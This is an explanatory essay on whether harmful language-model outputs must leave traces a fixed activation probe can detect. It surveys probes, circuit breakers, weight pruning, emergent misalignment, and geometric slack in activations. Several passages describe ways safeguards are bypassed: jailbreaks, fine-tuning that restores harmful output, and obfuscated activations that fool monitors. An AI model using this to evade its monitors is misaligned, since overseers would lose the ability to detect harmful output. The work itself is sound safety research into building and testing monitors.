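# Whether harmful outputs must leave a detectable trace in a language model's activations

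## What it means for an output to leave a trace inside the model

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. To choose each piece, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Whoever runs the model can record and inspect them, and some developers already use them to guard against misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors Google DeepMind built that use the activations of its Gemini models to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a comparable Anthropic system for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

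Detectors that read a model's activations are useful, but this doesn't show that a harmful output must come with internal states that a detector could pick out. The same output might come from so many different states that no detector chosen in advance covers them all. Whether a harmful output must be detectable depends on what counts as a detector and on when someone has to choose it.

### From a request to an answer

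Suppose a user types "How should I store bleach?" The software splits the request into about six tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and adds a few more to mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The model then looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers that stands for that token alone.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which means that these vectors pass through a stack of layers of the same design. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, and each token position carries 4,096 numbers from one layer to the next. The running vector at a position is the residual stream. Each layer adds two things to it. An attention component brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward component transforms the vector at each position separately.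 If x_ℓ is the vector at one position after layer ℓ, then

x_ℓ = x_{ℓ−1} + attention_ℓ + feedforward_ℓ

Each layer only adds to the vector it receives. The vector at any depth therefore equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have contributed, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. Information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones. Because "store" comes before "bleach" in the request, the vector at "bleach" can reflect that the question is about storing something, but the vector at "store" cannot reflect "bleach". Only the last position has access to the entire request.

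After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a score, or logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If there were only three candidates, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software draws one token at random in these proportions, say "Keep", and appends it to the text. "Keep" then gets its own position and passes through all the layers to produce the scores for the next token. This repeats until the model produces a token that ends the answer. An answer of 300 tokens therefore adds 300 positions' worth of activations at every layer to those for the request. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full equations.

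### Probes and where they read

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts some property, such as whether a request is harmful. To train one, a researcher collects texts with known labels, runs them through the model, stores the activations, and adjusts the probe's parameters until its predictions match the labels. The model itself does not change. The commonest kind is the linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold:

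flag if w · x + b > τ

Here x is an activation vector, w holds one learned weight for each number in x, b is a learned constant and τ is the threshold. Linear probes fit with the linear representation hypothesis, which is that models encode concepts as directions or linear subspaces of activation space. They also add very little computation, because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

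A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that later layers may ignore a property that a probe recovers easily, and that the probe may have learned to detect something that merely correlates with the property in the training texts. For a detector's purposes, then, a trace need not help cause the output.

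The position where a probe reads activations also affects what it can detect. Many probes read the last position of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole request but hasn't generated any output, so the operator can step in before the model answers. Kramár and colleagues also classify only what users send, although their probes combine scores from all the prompt's positions. They leave probes on the model's outputs to future work.

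A probe that reads only the activations at the prompt can't always predict whether the output will be harmful. Those activations are the same on every run, but the output tokens are sampled at random, so one request may end in a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. The probe gives both runs the same score. There is evidence that such probes respond to the request and not to what the model does with it. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted linear probes to 12 small models, some of which other people had altered so that they no longer refuse. The probes separated harmful from harmless requests equally well in the altered and ordinary models.

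Detection also depends on where in the prompt a probe is applied. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested probes at the last prompt position of three models with seven to eight billion parameters. They caught about 95% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 64% to 87% of the same requests inside jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies meant to bypass a model's safeguards and elicit harmful content. Whenever Doda could locate the original request inside a jailbreak that a probe had missed, the same probe fired at that request's tokens. Taking the highest score at any position doesn't solve the problem, because it also flagged every prompt in a set of harmless ones written to sound alarming. A statistical model of how the activations change along the prompt caught 90% to 95% of the prompts the probes had missed and flagged only 6% to 15% of the harmless ones.

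The alternative is to read activations at the tokens the model generates. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) averages them over the first few tokens of the answer, early enough to stop it before harmful content appears. Cunningham and colleagues score every token as the model produces it, but their training labels apply to a whole exchange. Two answers may open with the same harmless sentences before only one goes on to harmful detail, and a naive probe would learn to give the shared opening a 50% chance of being harmful. To address this, they average scores over 16 tokens at a time and, in training, give most weight to the stretches that the probe already scores as most harmful.

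### How to measure a detector

Lowering any probe's threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. The usual measure is recall at a given false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmful cases the probe catches when its threshold is set to flag a given share of harmless ones. If a probe with 80% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate screens 100,000 harmless exchanges and 100 harmful ones, it flags 1,000 of the harmless exchanges and 80 of the harmful ones. A person who reviews the alarms then finds about one real case in every 13 or 14.

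Another common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with 0.5 as chance. It is convenient because it needs no threshold, but a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most harmful cases at a low false-alarm rate. The best probes that Llorente-Saguer fitted had a mean AUROC of 0.982 and caught 80% of harmful requests at a 1% false-alarm rate. A publicly available safety classifier with nine billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% at the same false-alarm rate.

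The tolerable rate of false alarms depends on what a flag triggers. When a flag means a refusal, Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that a classifier refuses 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. In their final system, a flag from the probe instead sends the exchange to a classifier that uses more compute. A weighted sum of the two scores (0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier) then determines whether the system refuses. The probe could therefore flag about 5.5% of real traffic while the system as a whole refused 0.05%. The false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless texts are counted, so it is hard to interpret without knowing what they were. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset does not carry over to another, and that its probes flagged 29%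 to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

### Three claims about detection

Let h be one layer's activations at every position in the prompt and the answer. Let y be the text of the answer, and let c(y) be its harm label, 1 if the text is harmful and 0 if not. The layers above the chosen one compute only from h, so h determines the logits at every step, but not the random draw that selects each token.

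There is a standard way to take the randomness out. Instead of drawing from the probabilities directly, the software can add a random number to each logit and pick the token with the largest total. With logits 2, 1 and 0 and random numbers 0.1, 1.5 and 0.3, the totals are 2.1, 2.5 and 0.3, and the second token wins. If the random numbers come from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, each token wins exactly as often as its softmax probability says it should. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, use this to show that once the random numbers are settled, the whole text follows deterministically. The numbers can even be stored and used again: *Gumbel Machine* (2026) replays them after a change to the prompt, to see how a piece of student writing would have come out otherwise. With the sampling randomness held fixed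 in this way, one can write

y = g(h)

where g stands for everything the model does between the chosen layer and the finished text. It is a many-to-one map, a function that sends several different inputs to the same output, since a change in h too small to alter the winning token at any step leaves y as it was.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), the model answers prompts from a collection of toxic online comments. It always takes the most likely token, so there is no randomness to hold fixed. A separate classifier rates each answer, and c labels the answer toxic if the rating is 0.5 or more. The probe must predict this label from only the average of h over the generated tokens at one layer.

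Now let P be a limited family of probes, for instance all linear ones, and let D be a batch of outputs from one source, such as a test set or a week of traffic. Three claims about detection are easy to run together:

- The existence claim: there is a function f, however complicated, such that for every h, f(h) = c(g(h)).
- The simple-probe claim: for every batch D, there is a probe in P that separates the harmful outputs in D from the harmless ones.
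- The fixed-detector claim: there is a probe in P such that, for every batch D, it catches the harmful outputs in D at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

The last two claims differ in whether the same detector must work for every batch. Under the simple-probe claim, each batch can have its own probe, and a researcher may look at the batch before fitting it. Even if such a probe always exists, there may be no single detector that works for every batch, as the fixed-detector claim requires. That detector's parameters must be set before the activations it judges are produced, and it must also work on outputs from people who are trying to get past it.

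A toy model shows that some of these claims can hold while others fail. Suppose the activations consist of a single number, which is 0 for all harmless outputs, 3 for the harmful outputs in one batch, and −3 for those in another. One linear probe can detect the harmful outputs in the first batch by flagging everything above 1, and another can detect those in the second by flagging everything below −1. No single linear probe can detect both without also flagging the harmless outputs, because 0 lies between −3 and 3. The nonlinear rule "flag anything more than 1 away from 0" classifies every output correctly. The existence claim therefore holds here, the simple-probe claim holds for each batch, and the fixed-detector claim fails for linear probes. The simple-probe claim would also fail if the two batches were pooled, so it always needs a stated range of outputs.

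People disagree about which of these claims to accept. Those who think harmful outputs depend on a distinctive internal mechanism accept the existence claim and the simple-probe claim, and those who hold the strongest version of this view also accept the fixed-detector claim. Those who stress that many internal states lead to the same output can accept the existence claim, and can accept that a simple probe exists for any batch already collected. They deny the fixed-detector claim because they expect obfuscated activations, which a monitor scores as harmless although the output is harmful. Others think a model can produce harm without representing it. They can accept the existence claim, since c(g(h)) is itself a function of h, but they deny that a simple probe must exist, and so they also deny the fixed-detector claim.

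## The case that harmful outputs depend on a distinctive internal mechanism

The best case for a detectable trace starts from the fact that a model computes everything it writes from its activations, so it can't write a harmful answer without activations that lead to one. Users can phrase a harmful request in countless ways. But if every phrasing that gets a harmful answer has to put the model into the same kind of internal state, a defender can act on that state instead of trying to block each phrasing.

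Only the first part of this argument is certain, and it supports just the existence claim. It is an empirical question whether the states that lead to harmful text share something that the states leading to harmless text lack.

### Representation engineering and circuit breakers

The hope that harmful outputs have something in common inside the model goes back to representation engineering, which looks for concepts in the pattern of activations across many neurons instead of analyzing the network unit by unit. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a way to make progress on problems including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) divides the work into two steps. In representation reading, the only step a probe performs, a researcher runs the model on contrasting pairs of inputs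 and works out how the activations differ. In representation control, the researcher changes the activations to steer the output.

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) applied representation control to harmful outputs. They assumed that the representation behind a harmful output is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". If so, a defender only has to cover a well-defined set of outputs and doesn't need to anticipate new jailbreaks. They also argued that because a model writes an answer in many steps, an attacker has to keep control through all of them, and each step gives the defender another chance to stop the output.

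Their method trains a copy of the model while the original stays frozen. On harmful answers x_s, training pushes the copy's activations at chosen layers to point at right angles to the original's. On ordinary conversations x_r, it keeps the two sets of activations close together. The two quantities that training reduces are

L_s = max(0, cos(rep_orig(x_s), rep_copy(x_s)))

L_r = ‖rep_orig(x_r) − rep_copy(x_r)‖

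rep stands for the activations at the chosen layers, and cos is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training starts with all the weight on L_s and gradually moves weight to the other term until the two count equally. If harmful answers need the original activations, the copy should lose its ability to write such answers, however a user phrases the request.

Zou and colleagues reported that the retraining largely worked. Over ten test conditions, nine of them attacks, the average share of harmful requests that Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. They also tried reading the activations instead of changing them, using a linear probe that stopped the answer as soon as it flagged any token as harmful. On five of the conditions, the probe cut Mistral's average from 80.6% to 19.0%,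 compared with 11.2% for the retrained copy. However, the attackers in that test didn't know about the probe and didn't try to evade it.

One of their results fits poorly with the idea that a single internal state underlies all harmful outputs. They divided the training data into six categories, trained a separate model on each, and found that protection depended largely on how close the training category was to the one they tested. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities generalized better to other categories than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime.

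### Finding the weights that harmful answers need

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* that later evaluations found circuit breakers less robust than the first results suggested. Their study offers the most direct evidence for the mechanism. They set selected weights, the learned numbers that multiply a model's activations, to zero, which researchers call pruning, and checked what the model could no longer do.

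To select the weights, they needed a score for how much each one helps the model write harmful answers. For a request and its answer, together called x, the loss L(x) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that answer. It is low when the model is likely to write it. The score of a weight W_ij is

I(W_ij, x) = W_ij · ∂L(x)/∂W_ij

Setting the weight to zero changes it by −W_ij, so the loss changes by roughly −I. For example, if a weight is 0.5 and the derivative is −0.2, the score I is −0.1. Removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer less likely. The weights with the most negative scores, averaged over many examples, therefore contribute most to the harmful answers.

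Some of these weights help with harmful text only because they help with all text. To spare them, Orgad and colleagues computed a second score on ordinary instructions and answers. This one ignores the sign, because a weight with a large effect in either direction may matter to general ability. They then pruned

S(p, q) = S_harm(q) − S_benign(p)

which is the top fraction q of weights for harmful answers, minus any that are also in the top fraction p for ordinary ones. Each score used 412 examples. The harmful requests came from a public collection, AdvBench, and the answers from a version of the same model that the researchers had altered so that it no longer refused. The pruned weights made up approximately 0.0005% of the total, or about 40,000 in a model with eight billion.

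The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. An automated grader, StrongREJECT, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for both willingness and useful detail, so a vague answer scores low even if the model doesn't refuse. Since these models usually refuse direct requests, the researchers also tested them under jailbreaks. In the most demanding condition, they removed the weights behind refusal and started the model's answer with compliant words. If harmful content decreases in that condition, extra refusals are unlikely to be the reason.

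The unpruned Llama model scored 0.79 in this condition on 100 AdvBench requests set aside for tuning the method. Pruning cut the score by 82.3% when trivia accuracy could fall by at most 0.05, and by 97.0% when it could fall by up to 0.10. Removing random weights that matched the pruned ones in number, size and position in the network had essentially no effect.

The result is weaker on new requests. Orgad and colleagues tested these using five categories from HEx-PHI, a separate collection: malware, hate speech, physical harm, privacy violation and adult content. In the same demanding condition, Llama scored 0.67 before pruning and 0.35 after. The pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Pruning also worked unevenly against other jailbreaks. Against one that combined translation with a role-playing instruction, it cut all three models' scores by more than 99%. Against another that filled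 the prompt with 256 examples of compliance, it reduced Llama's score only from 0.425 to 0.239, and with 16 examples the pruned model scored slightly higher than the unpruned one. Harmful generation therefore depends heavily on the pruned weights, but much of it can continue without them.

The pruned set also has no sharp boundary. When the researchers kept those weights and removed the next-ranked ones instead, harmful output still fell, though by less. The weights are scattered through the network. Pruning refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers removed refusal about as well as pruning them everywhere. For harmful generation, the smallest sufficient range in Llama was half the model's layers, and in the Qwen models no range of up to half was enough. It is therefore not obvious which layer a single-layer probe should read, although a late layer may still carry what earlier ones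 have added to the residual stream.

### One mechanism for many kinds of harm

Orgad and colleagues tested whether different kinds of harmful output, such as malware and hate speech, depend on separate weights. They selected weights using examples of one category, excluding any examples that also belonged to a second, then pruned those weights and measured harmful output in the second category. Pruning for any one category substantially reduced harm in all the others, which would not be expected if the weights were separate. The sets of weights for different categories also overlapped more with each other than with a set for answering trivia questions.

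This is stronger evidence for a shared mechanism than the circuit-breaker study gave. It would be less interesting if the method could isolate any ability, so the researchers also tried it on factual knowledge, using 1,000 trivia questions. Lower factual accuracy came with a roughly proportional loss of harmful generation, so they couldn't remove factual knowledge while keeping harmful generation.

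The comparison is somewhat lopsided because StrongREJECT gives higher scores to answers with specific information. A model that loses factual knowledge should therefore score lower on harmful requests, even if recalling facts and producing harmful content use different weights. A narrower ability, such as writing legal contracts, would have been a fairer test. Orgad and colleagues accept that other abilities may be separable too, and they isolated refusal themselves.

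The weights also may not correspond to harm as such. After pruning, Llama refused 70.1% of a set of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2.3%. The Qwen models still answered most of them but often apologised first. Orgad and colleagues take this as a sign that the mechanism is tied to the topics a model has learned to refuse. A detector built on this mechanism might then flag many harmless questions on those topics.

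### What alignment training contributes

Harmful generation is easiest to separate in models that have had alignment training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and prefer acceptable answers. The table gives Orgad and colleagues' results for the 100 AdvBench requests in the most demanding condition. The last two columns show the largest reduction in harmfulness for a given loss of trivia accuracy.

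| Model | Harm score before pruning | Cut, losing at most 0.05 | Cut, losing at most 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.79 | 82.3% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.64 | 95.2% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.66 | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.66 | 12.2% | 39.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B after supervised fine-tuning | 0.60 | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B after preference training | 0.64 | 83.1% | 94.1% |
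| OLMo-3-7B after reinforcement learning | 0.62 | 72.8% | 95.6% |

Mistral's developers trained it to follow instructions but gave it no explicit safety training. Pruning cut its harmfulness by 90.4% at the 0.10 limit when its refusal weights were still in place, but by only 39.7% without them. Much of the larger reduction therefore came from extra refusal.

The three OLMo rows are successive stages of one model. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, harmful generation was still hard to separate. It became much easier to separate after the next stage, which trained the model to prefer aligned answers to misaligned ones. Orgad and colleagues infer that alignment training gathers harmful generation into fewer weights, although they say that only a more controlled experiment could show which part of the training is responsible. Separation also improved steadily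 with size in the Qwen family, up to 32 billion parameters. They couldn't separate harmful generation in the model with 1.5 billion.

The distinctive mechanism may be partly a product of training. That would help a developer who wants to monitor its own large, well-aligned model, but it gives little reason to expect the same mechanism in small models or in models without safety training.

### Producing harm and recognising it

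Orgad and colleagues found that generating harmful text relies on largely different weights from identifying harmful requests or explaining why they are harmful. Pruning the weights tied to harmful generation cut Llama's score for producing harmful text from 0.55 to 0.04 in one test, but the model still labelled essentially every harmful request as harmful. The score for its explanations fell only from 4.6 to 4.2 on a five-point scale. After pruning, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still identified 90% of harmful requests, down from 99%.

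Pruning affected recognition too. The pruned Llama model classified 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%. Both models also refused so often, even when asked only to explain or classify, that the researchers had to supply the opening words of the answer to measure anything.

Even so, this dissociation complicates the case for a detectable trace, because even if harmful generation has its own mechanism, existing probes may not detect it. A probe that separates harmful from harmless requests may instead detect the model's recognition of harm, which remains when the model can barely produce harmful output. Llorente-Saguer's probes would fit this explanation, since they worked equally well whether or not the model refused.

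### Emergent misalignment

A shared mechanism could also explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. For example, a model trained to give risky financial advice may suggest street racing to someone who says they are bored. If many kinds of misbehaviour use the same weights, training on risky financial advice should strengthen those weights and so cause misbehaviour on other topics. Removing the weights before fine-tuning should then keep the misbehaviour from spreading.

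Orgad and colleagues tested this with bad medical advice, dangerous advice on extreme sports and risky financial advice. For each topic, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples, had it answer another 1,000 prompts, and used those answers to score the weights for pruning. They then pruned the original model and fine-tuned it on the same 5,000 examples. The pruned model gave substantially fewer misaligned answers outside the topic. In most cases this also happened when the weights were chosen using one topic and the fine-tuning examples came from another. The pruned models still learned to give bad advice on the training topic as readily as the unpruned ones.

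However, pruning the weights behind answers to harmful requests reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less. There may therefore be at least two shared mechanisms, one for complying with harmful requests and one for the spread of bad behaviour after fine-tuning, and a detector that finds the first could miss the second.

### From necessary weights to a detectable state

Even if harmful generation in a well-aligned model needs a small set of weights, someone defending the claim that harmful outputs leave a detectable trace still has to show that using those weights produces activations a probe can separate from harmless ones.

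Further training can change a model's dependence on this mechanism. When Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned pruned models on 30 harmful examples, the models regained some of their ability to produce harmful output. Matched answers from pruned and unpruned models then often had only modestly different StrongREJECT scores, though a second automated judge rated more of the pruned models' answers as useless to a malicious user. Anyone who can fine-tune a model may therefore be able to restore harmful output through a mechanism that a detector built for the original model was not trained to detect.

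Orgad and colleagues claim that these weights are necessary for harmful generation, not that activity in them is sufficient to produce it. If the model can't give a harmful answer without some activity in these weights, a detector that flags all such activity will miss no harmful answers. It could still raise false alarms, because the same activity may accompany harmless text. A removal test doesn't measure how often that happens, but the refusals of harmless financial questions suggest it could be often.

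Weights are also the same for every input, whereas a detector has to tell inputs apart. Knowing which weights matter could narrow the search to the activations they multiply, which do vary, but it wouldn't show which values indicate harm. Suppose a single weight w, equal to 1, multiplies an activation x, and the later layers produce harmful text whenever wx is above 1 or below -1. Setting w to 0 ends harmful output, which is the best result a removal test can give. Yet no single threshold on x would separate harmful values from harmless ones, because harmful values lie on both sides, as in the earlier toy model. A real model has tens of thousands of such weights spread over many layers, and the pruning results don't show how many different patterns of activations through them lead to harmful text.

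## The case that no fixed detector can cover every harmful state

Even if a harmful answer depends on certain weights, it may arise from so many different activations that no detector chosen in advance recognises them all. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) describes two possibilities. If harmful behaviour requires activations that align with a single "harmfulness direction", a linear probe that reads that direction will always detect it. If many separate regions of activation space lead to harmful behaviour, a monitor may cover only some of them.

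Those who expect many regions start their argument from the slack in a transformer, which is how much its activations can change without changing the output text. This slack is easy to describe at the last layer, where almost all of it comes from one step, and harder to describe at earlier layers.

### Many states for one token

Imagine a model with three tokens in its vocabulary and only two numbers, x and y, in the vector that it multiplies by the output matrix. The columns of the matrix are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The logits are therefore x, y and −x−y. Four states give these results:

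| State (x, y) | Logits for tokens 1, 2 and 3 | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, −4 | 88.0%, 11.9%, 0.1% |
| (3, −2) | 3, −2, −1 | 97.6%, 0.7%, 1.8% |
| (1, 3) | 1, 3, −4 | 11.9%, 88.0%, 0.1% |
| (1, −3) | 1, −3, 2 | 26.8%, 0.5%, 72.7% |

If the software always picks the most likely token, the states (3, 1) and (3, −2) both produce token 1. A probe that flags every state with y above 0 flags (3, 1) but not (3, −2), although the output is the same.

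The probabilities still reflect the difference between those two states. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of tokens 1 and 3 is 2x + y, and for tokens 2 and 3 it is x + 2y. Anyone who knows both ratios exactly can solve for x and y. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that exact next-token probabilities determine the final state up to a linear transformation. The matrix that links the two must have full rank, which means that every change to the state alters at least one of the ratios.

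They recover the state after normalisation, a step that nearly all current models apply just before the output matrix. One common version divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, so (3, 1) and (6, 2) both become about (1.34, 0.45). Normalisation discards a vector's length and keeps its direction. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) describe normalised states as lying on a sphere, which the output matrix stretches into an ellipse. A probe applied before normalisation can give different results for vectors that normalisation makes identical. For example, a threshold of y > 1.5 would flag (6, 2) but not (3, 1). A defender can fix this by normalising the vector before applying the probe.

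The rest of the slack at the last layer comes from picking a single token. Token 1 wins when its logit beats both of the others, which means x > y and x > −x−y, or

−2x < y < x

The states that satisfy this form a wedge with its point at the origin and an angle of about 108°. A linear probe flags everything on one side of a straight line, so to catch the whole wedge it has to flag 180° of directions, at least 72° of which lead to other tokens. For instance, the threshold x > 0 also flags (1, 3), which produces token 2. Changing the threshold to x > y excludes (1, 3) but still flags (1, −3), which produces token 3. If states pointed in every direction equally often, any linear probe that caught all of token 1 would have a false-alarm rate of at least about 28%. A detector that checks both x > y and y > −2x would make no mistakes.

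Real models have the same kind of regions in many more dimensions. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) divide the last layer's activation space according to the most likely next token. They plot a flat slice of this space for a version of Qwen-2 with half a billion parameters. The slice passes through the final states for "The quick brown fox", "https://" and "In a distant future", which fall in the regions for "jumps", "www" and a comma. An exact detector for one token has to compare its logit with that of every other token in the vocabulary. Each comparison is linear, and the model has already computed the logits. So although a single linear threshold can't separate the many states that lead to one token from all the others, those states can still be detected at the last layer.

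### More slack in earlier layers

Activations from earlier in the model pass through more layers, which offer more ways for different activations to end in the same output. The attention and feed-forward components usually normalise their input too, and *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) points out that this makes a layer many-to-one. Feed-forward components also contain non-linear steps. The simplest replaces every negative number with zero, so −1 and −4 have the same effect.

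These losses aren't final, because the residual stream carries the original vector past each component. Suppose the next layer adds (0, 2) to both (3, 1) and (6, 2). The results, (3, 3) and (6, 4), point in different directions, so the difference in length has become a difference in direction. But a later layer may not use that difference, or may add something that cancels it. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports such cancelling. After a vector was added to the residual stream, the component along that vector shrank exponentially over the following layers, and the altered stream came to point in nearly the same direction as the unaltered one. A probe at a late layer might therefore have less variety to cover than one at an early layer.

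The same information can also reach the output by different routes, because attention draws on earlier token positions. Suppose two positions hold the numbers a and b, and the answer is harmful whenever a + b exceeds 2. A probe on a alone catches (3, 0) but misses (0, 3). A probe on the sum catches both, but its designer has to know that the two positions can substitute for each other.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different activations. This is compatible with the argument above, because different activations can still produce the same text.

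Several experiments have measured how far activations can move without changing the output much. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" as the last word. They recorded each prompt's vector at the last position after the first layer, then moved from one vector to the other in small, equal steps, running the rest of the model at each step. For unrelated prompts, the output hardly changed at first, jumped partway along, and then hardly changed again. Meanwhile, hundreds or thousands of units inside the feed-forward components switched sign. The jumps were sharper in larger models, up to seven billion parameters, and sharpened during training, while the output of untrained models changed almost evenly. Janiak and colleagues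 saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, did find flat stretches of this kind in Gemma-2-9B and in five other models. They also found that the slack is uneven. They rotated the vector at the second layer towards various directions and recorded how far it could turn before the state near the end of the model changed substantially. Some of the directions stood for concepts such as gender, wealth or sentiment, and came from the difference between the average activations for contrasting prompts. If s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of the change along two such directions, the flat stretch ended roughly where

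w₁s₁ᵖ + w₂s₂ᵖ = constant

with w₁ and w₂ for the model's sensitivity to each direction. An exponent p of 2 means that, after allowing for those weights, the model treats a mixture of the two directions like either one alone. Random directions gave about 2, and concept directions gave about 2.3. For two equally sensitive concepts, an even mixture then has to be about 5% larger than a change along one of them to have the same effect.

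That is a small difference, but by one measure of the output, the most sensitive directions had about 70 times the effect of the least sensitive. If harmfulness lies along a sensitive direction, there is less room to change a probe's reading without changing the answer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim didn't test harmfulness, and their result is no reason to assume that every direction can be changed equally freely without affecting the output.

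A cruder test is to delete part of the activations. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, removed the 128 directions in a middle-layer vector to which the prediction loss seemed most sensitive. This shifted the next-token probabilities by only 0.06 nats in Mistral-7B and 0.20 in Qwen3-14B, on a measure of the distance between two distributions that is 0 when they are identical. When Bell kept those 128 directions and deleted everything else, predictions in these larger models moved by 5 to 10 nats. So a modern model can lose a good deal of a middle-layer state and still predict nearly the same next token. This result is tentative, because Bell estimated the directions for the larger models from just 200 examples, and different halves of the examples gave different directions. In the older GPT-2 models, deleting the 128 directions disrupted predictions more than deleting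 everything else.

All these experiments set the model's activations directly. A person who can only type has to reach a state through a prompt, and many of the states in a flat stretch may be unreachable that way. The number of possible prompts is finite, but that hardly helps a defender, because Qwen2's vocabulary of 151,936 tokens allows more than 10⁵¹ prompts of ten tokens. The measurements show that the later layers tolerate a wide range of states, but not how much of that range ordinary text can reach.

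### From one token to a whole text

Harmfulness is a property of a whole text, which makes it harder to detect than the choice of a single token. A dangerous answer may consist entirely of words that are harmless on their own.

Meyer and colleagues extend their regions from one token to a sequence. The region for a given text contains every set of vectors at the prompt's positions from which the model would produce exactly that text, taking the most likely token each time. The region has to be defined over all the prompt's positions, not just the last, because attention draws on the whole prompt as the answer continues. The regions shrink exponentially as the text gets longer. With Qwen2's vocabulary, a region takes up on average 1/151,936 of the space for one token and about one part in 23 billion for two.

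A long answer constrains the activations much more tightly than a single token does, which would help a defender who had only one harmful text to look for. But a defender has to catch every harmful text, including paraphrases, translations and answers to requests that nobody has made yet. The harmful part of activation space is the union of the regions that produce these texts, and a union can have a complicated shape even when each region is simple.

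This is true even in the three-token model. Suppose tokens 2 and 3 are harmful and token 1 is not. Then the states (1, 3) and (1, −3) are harmful, but their midpoint, (1, 0), produces token 1. As in the earlier toy model, any linear probe that flags both harmful states also flags the harmless one between them.

However, a union of many regions can also be simple. Take a model with four tokens whose output vectors are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The token whose signs match those of x and y wins. If the harmful tokens are (1, 1) and (1, −1), then x > 0 detects harm perfectly. If the harmful tokens are instead (1, 1) and (−1, −1), harm occurs whenever x and y have the same sign, and no linear threshold can separate it from the rest. The two cases have the same model and the same number of regions, and differ only in which outputs count as harmful.

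Counting regions therefore can't settle whether a fixed detector exists, and formal proofs about the limits of fixed detectors need further assumptions. The answer depends on whether training has arranged the states that lead to harmful texts so that they share something simple, like the positive x in the four-token model. Orgad and colleagues found that pruning for one kind of harm reduces the others, which suggests some common structure but doesn't show that all the states from which the model would write something harmful share it.

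The exact detector in the existence claim, c(g(h)), saves no computation, because it reproduces the whole computation from the activations to the finished answer. For a text, this means running all the later layers once for each new token and then judging what the text means, whereas the equivalent computation for a single token was a list of linear comparisons.

### Evidence that representations are malleable

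Geometry shows that many different states could lead to harmful output. Bailey and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that they do, mainly from experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In some tests, their monitors' recall fell from 100% to 0% while 90% of attempts to obtain harmful output still succeeded. In another experiment, attacks could still evade the monitor after more than 70 rounds of retraining.

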